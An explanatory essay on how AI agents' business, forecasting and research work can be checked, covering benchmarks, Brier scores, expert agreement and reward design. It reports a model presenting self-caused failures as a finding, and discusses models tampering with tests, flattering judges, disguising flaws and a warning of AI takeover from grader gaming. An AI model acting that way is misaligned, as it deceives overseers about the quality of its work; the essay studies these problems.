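The latest and largest of these tests shows how an outcome measure that looks fair can reward the wrong thing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* asks models to invent real businesses and earn as much as they can. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses at the end of November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a payment system and email, and had to deliver within 24 hours and give easy refunds.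 After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

Andon Labs' page lists sales and losses for individual businesses. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Shack Atlas made none and lost $30. Among eight of the businesses, the four that made sales each lost more than any of the four that made none. An agent that did nothing would have outperformed all 15 businesses. Businesses pay for advertising before it brings in customers, so profit after three days mostly measures how little the agent spent. A year-long test would be fairer, but with five businesses per model, it would probably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more.

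### Scoring forecasts

A company can get more results, and get them sooner, by checking an agent's predictions instead of its decisions. A market study implies many small forecasts, such as whether a rival will cut its price below 250 euros by June. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives the price cut a 70 percent chance, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the cut happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

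Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters gain nothing on average by exaggerating their confidence. If the true chance of an event is 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 90 percent averages 0.25, the same as answering 50 percent every time.

A single forecast is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If events have an 80 percent chance, a forecaster who says 80 percent scores only 0.01 better per question, on average, than one who says 70 percent. Detecting that gap takes about 500 independent questions at the error rates used in the launch example. But an agent can make 500 forecasts in an afternoon, and many will resolve within weeks.

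With many forecasts, people can also check whether events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

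AI systems now do about as well as the best people on short-term forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress at the time. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the 2026 comparison relies on extrapolation.

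The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question on the platform's own scale. Metaculus found that the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, which is far too small to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

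A company might get less out of these systems than the scores suggest. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecaster receives the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August beat that price after a correction for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about leading models, but finds that superforecasters added much more information in the one human round available. There is no market price for German demand for countertop dishwashers, so a system that mainly repeats prices would have none to use.

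ForecastBench also asks about data series such as interest rates, where AI systems match the superforecasters without a market to copy. In *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objects that questions should come from people who have decisions to make, because otherwise forecasting risks becoming a parlor game.

Decisions also require conditional forecasts, which are harder. The appliance company wants to know what it will earn if it launches and if it does not. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

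Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If the company launches products only in good years, launches and high profits will go together whether or not the launches cause the profits. The company will also take only one of the two options, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. To study forecasts of cause and effect, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as often as they like, so they can compare the outcomes of both options. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to appliance sales.

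Good scores on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones either. Alexander points out that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one.

### When an expert's judgment deserves trust

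A merger decision can't be checked against an experiment, a simulation or a long series of forecasts, so someone has to judge the reasoning. Graders can mark some business documents pass or fail, but only if someone has already decided what a good answer contains. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) grade finance and legal tasks this way in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

Klein had studied fire commanders who made impressively good quick decisions, while Kahneman had spent a career on experiments in which intuition failed. They still agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

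Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, from signs they could not at first describe. Stock pickers do not meet them, because prices already reflect any public information that would help. Long-term political forecasting is similar. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. The professionals' good results on Metaculus are consistent with this, because questions there resolve within months. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

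People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early 20th century who predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed it by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. A manager who gives a favorite product most of the advertising budget can likewise help cause the sales that seem to confirm the choice.

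An expert can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but bad at judging whether its stock is underpriced. The appliance company could trust a retail buyer who has watched the weekly sales of hundreds of machines to predict the dishwasher's first-month sales at 300 euros. But the same buyer may have seen only two entries into a foreign market, and the result of each took years to become clear.

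The expert's confidence does not help tell these cases apart. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when the information fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. A market study that cites five reports, all based on the same survey, could make a reader feel sure for this reason.

Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert. In a review of 136 comparisons that Kahneman and Klein discuss, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas were more accurate in about half and experts in only eight. Much of this advantage comes from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. A bank can build a formula for loan decisions because it has thousands of similar cases with clear outcomes, but it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A company with three mergers in its history has too few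 cases to build a formula.

Kahneman and Klein recommend another aid for such cases, the premortem. Before committing to a plan, the team imagines that it has failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People can generate more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, and the exercise brings out doubts that colleagues tend to suppress once an organization has committed to a plan. An AI agent could add to the list of reasons, but the premortem does not show which of them are likely.

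### Matching the check to the decision

| Decision | Best available check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| A price on a website | Randomized test | Effects after the test ends |
| Which loans to approve | Formula built on past cases | Rejected applicants and changed conditions |
| How to stock a vending machine | Simulation, then a small real trial | Conduct that does not affect the balance |
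| Whether a rival will cut its price | Brier scores over hundreds of forecasts | What to do about it |
| Whether to enter a market | Pilot sales, scored forecasts and experts on the parts they know | Results years later, and the option not taken |
| Whether to merge | Checks on the figures, a premortem and expert judgment | Whether the merger was the better choice |

A company can often turn part of a large decision into a smaller one that is easier to check. Before committing to Germany, it could have the agent forecast orders, returns and complaints, sell a few hundred dishwashers online, and then compare the forecasts with the results. The company should choose the questions itself, since an agent that picks its own can pick easy ones. To settle part of the dispute about plumbing, the company could try the machine on the taps of 400 randomly chosen tenants and estimate the share of kitchens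 the machine fits to within about 5 percentage points.

A merger decision has fewer parts that can be tested beforehand. The buyer can count how many customers the two firms share and check the target's accounts, but it cannot combine the two workforces for a month to see whether they get along.

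## How much still rests on human judgment

A buyer cannot test a merger before making it, so they rely on someone's opinion of it. Some argue that long, open-ended tasks also tend to depend on human judgment, because people cannot write down everything they want from the work before they see it.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Finished work can break a rule that someone has never stated, and the Qwen Team notes in *The Verification Horizon* that it is hard to predict which results will reveal such rules. To find out whether the work breaks one, that person has to look at it, or a model has to predict how they would react.

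Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an example in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). In February, its researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that Ho had already published. The model received the survey data behind the article and used earlier articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey questions. Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds, each a sentence or two long. The model added the graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the text still had inaccuracies, stilted sentences and poorly explained terms. Ho concluded that it would be better to rewrite the article from scratch.

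Ho had written the original and knew what a good version looked like, but still needed forty comments to describe part of it. But this was one writer's experience, and newer models have since surpassed the one Ho used. A model given enough of Ho's reactions might meet many of these requirements without Ho stating them.

### Writing the standard once

One reply is that people need to use their judgment only once, to write the standard, which a program or an AI judge can then apply. The freelance marketplace Upwork tested AI agents in roughly this way, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Upwork used 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed to the clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. An agent's work had to meet every critical criterion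 to count as complete.

That comes to between 1,610 and 6,440 criteria, each for a job that somebody had already finished. The experts did their judging before the grading. An appliance company that needs a single market study would save little by doing the same, because it would pay an expert to write a rubric for one use and still not know what the rubric left out.

The effort is worthwhile when the same kind of task recurs many times. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, advises software developers to turn each mistake an agent makes into a test or a shared rule, so that the agent does not repeat it. Osmani also recommends property tests, in which a person states a rule that must always hold, such as that decoding an encoded file returns the original, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. These tests catch failures in cases nobody anticipated, but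 a person still has to think of the rule. In a market study, the rule might be that expected buyers never outnumber households. Osmani still expects a person to take responsibility for the finished software and to review the evidence from such checks as well as the code.

A company can estimate how complete its list of rules has become. Suppose it has read 20 market studies and recorded every objection, and six of the objections came up in only one study. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of one-time objections by the number of studies:

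6/20 = 0.3

The company should therefore expect about 0.3 new objections in the next study, or one in every three or four studies. If six objections had each come up only once after 100 studies, the estimate would be 0.06, and the company might stop reading every study closely. The estimate assumes that the next study resembles the earlier ones, so it doesn't help when the company studies its first merger. It also counts only the objections that readers notice.

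### Epoch's hand-graded tasks

Epoch has tested how well current models meet its standards for its own work. In the October 2026 round, six leading models each attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt per task without human help.

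In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored the models' work by the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent each. The researchers count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also be less than two thirds of the way to doing the job, since the criteria they met may have been the easier ones.

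The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that involved judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The numbers could be accurate, so recomputing them would not reveal the problem, and a reader has to ask why so many runs returned no answer.

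In another task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but put too much information in its chart, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

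| Model | Capabilities Index | Score by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

The score of 174 was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in how useful one employer finds their work, as the table shows. But a single attempt at each of a few tasks is a small sample. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference would be about 25/√11, or 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at this work, but weak evidence of how much better.

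In the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Replacing Epoch's graders with the same models would therefore be a problem, because the models would have approved work that the graders rejected.

The two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, another benchmark of professional work, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks, which 14 specialist partners helped to write. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being bad at software engineering. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology, and left out others such as real estate. Epoch tested the work of a single research group, including its graphic design. Both rankings may be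 right for the work they cover, so a company that makes appliances cannot assume that either applies to its own work.

### How often experts agree

If the final check is an expert's opinion, its reliability depends partly on whether another expert would agree. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, experts compare finished pieces of work without an answer key. The newsletter Justified Posteriors reports that the experts agreed on which piece was better only 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

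The figure of 70 percent is compatible with two quite different situations. In one, every comparison has a better answer that most experts would choose, and each expert picks it with the same probability *r*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = 0.7

which gives *r* ≈ 0.82. A majority vote would then find the better answer 91 percent of the time with three experts and 95 percent of the time with five, so a company could fix the problem by asking more people.

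In the other situation, experts always agree on 40 percent of the comparisons and are split evenly on the other 60 percent. They would still agree 70 percent of the time, because half of the split cases match by chance. But adding experts would not settle the split cases, which depend on taste. Even a perfect AI judge could match a given expert at most 70 percent of the time.

A company could find out how far experts agree on what makes a study good by having ten of them compare the same two studies. In most cases they would probably agree only in part. For example, they may all reject a study with invented figures but disagree about whether a cautious recommendation is better than a bold one.

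People agree more when the question is narrower. The human graders in the SAURON experiment disagreed on 5 percent of individual criteria, while METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of patches that their own projects had already merged. The two figures are not directly comparable, because two graders would agree on many criteria by chance, but they fit the idea that most disagreement arises when someone has to weigh everything together.

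AI judges have the same difficulty, as the Qwen Team found when its judges had to choose between two web pages.

Disagreement among experts weakens the argument for human judgment, since a tired or hurried expert may be a worse judge than a model trained on careful panels' ratings. Simple formulas already beat experts in some fields because they are more consistent. But in those fields, researchers could check both the formulas and the experts against what happened later. For a market study, they could show only that the model agrees with the panel, which may be wrong.

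A comparison also counts all losses equally. Of the GDPval tasks that the AI lost, 2.7 percent involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or suggesting something physically harmful. A model that wins 50 percent of its comparisons could be more useful than one that wins 60 percent if the second recommends fraud once in a hundred tasks.

### Learning from users' reactions

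Developers can learn from the people who asked for the work, who care whether it is good, instead of hiring experts. The Qwen Team did this with conversations between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labeled about 536,000 exchanges by whether the engineer's next message was positive, negative or neutral. It had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt. For example, an engineer who wrote "no, revert it" was clearly unhappy, and one who accepted the result and asked for the next feature was probably satisfied.

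The judge also recorded whether a complaint was fair, because an engineer might complain even when the assistant had followed instructions. Of the negative reactions, 57 percent were about faulty execution and 21 percent were about a misunderstanding of the request.

The team then compared three ways of training on the conversations. The simplest trained the model to imitate everything the assistant had written. Another gave slightly more weight to the parts that users liked and less to those they disliked. The third, which the team calls Span-KTO, pushes the model away from disliked work. For each stretch of text that a user liked or disliked, it calculates

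*r* = Σ (log π − log π₀)

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to each token, π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy made before training, and the sum runs over the tokens in the stretch. If *r* is positive, the model has become more likely to write that stretch. Training raises *r* for work that users liked and lowers it for work they disliked, relative to a running average. The model learns from neutral stretches by ordinary imitation.

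Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 59.8 percent of tasks, against 54.2 percent for plain imitation. The largest gain was 13.3 points, from 14.8 to 28.1 percent, on the company's private software benchmark. On an instruction-following benchmark, Span-KTO scored 67.4 percent, barely above the 67.0 percent from changing the weights alone.

When the team gave the disliked work no weight, the model averaged 37.2 percent on three public benchmarks, against 41.8 percent for plain imitation. Replies that annoyed the user still contained a lot of competent code. Giving the disliked work slightly less weight raised the average to 44.4 percent.

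These are good results for a signal that takes no extra effort from users. But most of the benchmarks grade code, so the gains mainly show that complaints helped the model write working software, not that the engineers liked the new model better. The team also reports large improvements in the model's behavior on tasks it fails, including 34.5 percent in efficiency and 26.5 percent in communication, but an AI judge gave those scores.

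It is also unclear whether the method would work outside programming. An engineer usually runs the code within minutes and complains if it crashes. At first, a manager who receives a market study can react only to how it reads. If the company launched the dishwasher and it sold badly, the complaint would come a year later, and the manager might blame the advertising.

### The burden of checking

Every approach that relies on people takes up their time, and checking is harder to plan than writing. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls this the verification burden. She argues that writers generally know when they are done, but checkers have to decide what to check without knowing whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like, so it is much less obvious when to stop (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). Checkers also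 remain responsible for work they did not do.

A simple model shows why it is hard to know when to stop checking. Suppose a reader finds half of the remaining errors in each hour of checking, and each error that gets through wastes five hours of the company's time. If a study starts with four errors, the first hour of checking saves 2 × 5 = 10 hours, and the next three save 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A fifth would save only 0.6, less than the hour it takes, so the reader should stop after four hours, with 0.25 errors left on average. But if the same study is so polished that the reader expects only one error, the same reasoning suggests stopping after two hours, which leaves one error on average. A reader who finds three errors in that time would probably get suspicious and carry on, so stopping too early is most likely when the errors are hard to see.

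Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. Readers who look for fake citations will find fewer of them, and may more often conclude that the rest is sound.

Even simple errors get past people. According to Fortune (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte produced two reports in 2025, for government clients in Australia and Canada, that were full of fabrications. Nobody knows how many similar reports went unnoticed.

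Evidence on the total time spent checking is weaker. Wilkins mentions an analysis in which workers who checked AI output spent more of their own time than colleagues who did not use AI, and concludes that errors have wiped out the productivity gains. That conclusion is too strong, because people who check carefully may have harder jobs. Checking time also varies by task. A person can judge a simple chart at a glance, but a finding about how models behave takes longer to check. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

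### What each kind of judge rewards

Developers train models on judgments of their work, so the kind of judge they choose affects which faults a model learns. Models trained on automatic checks learn to pass those checks, sometimes by copying an existing fix or tampering with the tests. Models trained with a judge that stands in for human opinion learn to win its approval, partly through real quality and partly through sycophancy, which means catering to the judge's preferences at the expense of what is true or useful.

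Sycophancy only works on a judge with preferences. If the appliance company's managers already want to enter Germany, they may rate a study that recommends entry above an equally careful one that advises against it. Lean has no preferences, so flattery cannot help a false theorem pass. Sycophancy is also less effective when the judge discovers the truth quickly. An engineer can soon expose a flattering description of a program by running it, but a flattering forecast can be rewarded months before anyone sees the sales.

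Training on approval can also hide flaws without any flattery. Suppose an average study has two obvious flaws and two subtle ones, and a reader notices 90 percent of the obvious flaws and 10 percent of the subtle ones, or 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 flaws per study. The table compares this case with two possible results of training.

| Study | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Total | Noticed by the reader |
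|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Model learns to avoid obvious flaws | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Model learns to disguise obvious flaws | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

In both cases the reader notices about 80 percent fewer flaws and will probably be pleased with the progress, but in the last row the studies are just as bad as before. The reader could tell the two cases apart only by examining some studies much more closely, or by planting known flaws and measuring what share of them other readers catch.

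### When a reward combines both

Developers often mix the two kinds of judge, hoping that each will cover for the other. Suppose the reward for a market study is

R = 0.5A + 0.5J

where A is the share of citations and sums that pass an automatic check, and J is an AI judge's opinion of the whole study, from 0 to 1. A study with A = 0.9 and J = 0.6 earns 0.75. Correcting every remaining citation would add only 0.05. If adopting the tone that the judge prefers raised J to 0.9, it would add 0.15. Once the model gets nearly all of the citations right, almost all of the reward it can still gain comes from persuading the judge.

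Multiplying the two scores helps a little, because a study whose citations all fail then gets zero, however persuasive it is. But among studies with good citations, the more persuasive ones still score higher.

In experiments so far, models have mostly exploited the part of the checking process that was easiest to fool. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, fixed rules rejected near-empty answers, but a small model accepted them and the rules could not overrule it.

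The Qwen Team's work on web pages shows that it matters what evidence the judge sees. In one setup, AI judges looked at fixed material, such as the source code and screenshots. The model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then built a judge that tests the page in use:

1. A model reads the page's structure and the user's request and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
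2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen.
3. The judge scores the recording and the code against a checklist.

With this judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher. When the team used it to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The judge was still a language model making subjective judgments about design, but it could check whether a button worked, so padding the code no longer helped. Little of a market study can be tested this way. The judge could open the cited shop pages, but it could not test the forecast.

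None of these experiments trained a model on long research or business reports with both kinds of reward, so it is uncertain which failure would dominate there. Most likely, the checkable parts would become accurate and the flaws would shift to the parts that depend on opinion, such as which findings to emphasize. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of an experiment is the sort of flaw that could survive such training, although there is no evidence that training on approval caused it.

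Paul Christiano fears much worse consequences. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The experiments with flawed verifiers support this premise, but they do not show that gaming a grader leads to an attempt to seize control, or that this would happen so soon. Those parts of the forecast rest largely on Christiano's own judgment.

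The warning is compatible with Christiano's 2022 claim that checking research is much easier than producing it. A careful expert might notice in an afternoon that a market study was written to score well rather than to be accurate. But during training the reward comes from a cheaper judge, and the expert sees only the few studies that someone forwards.
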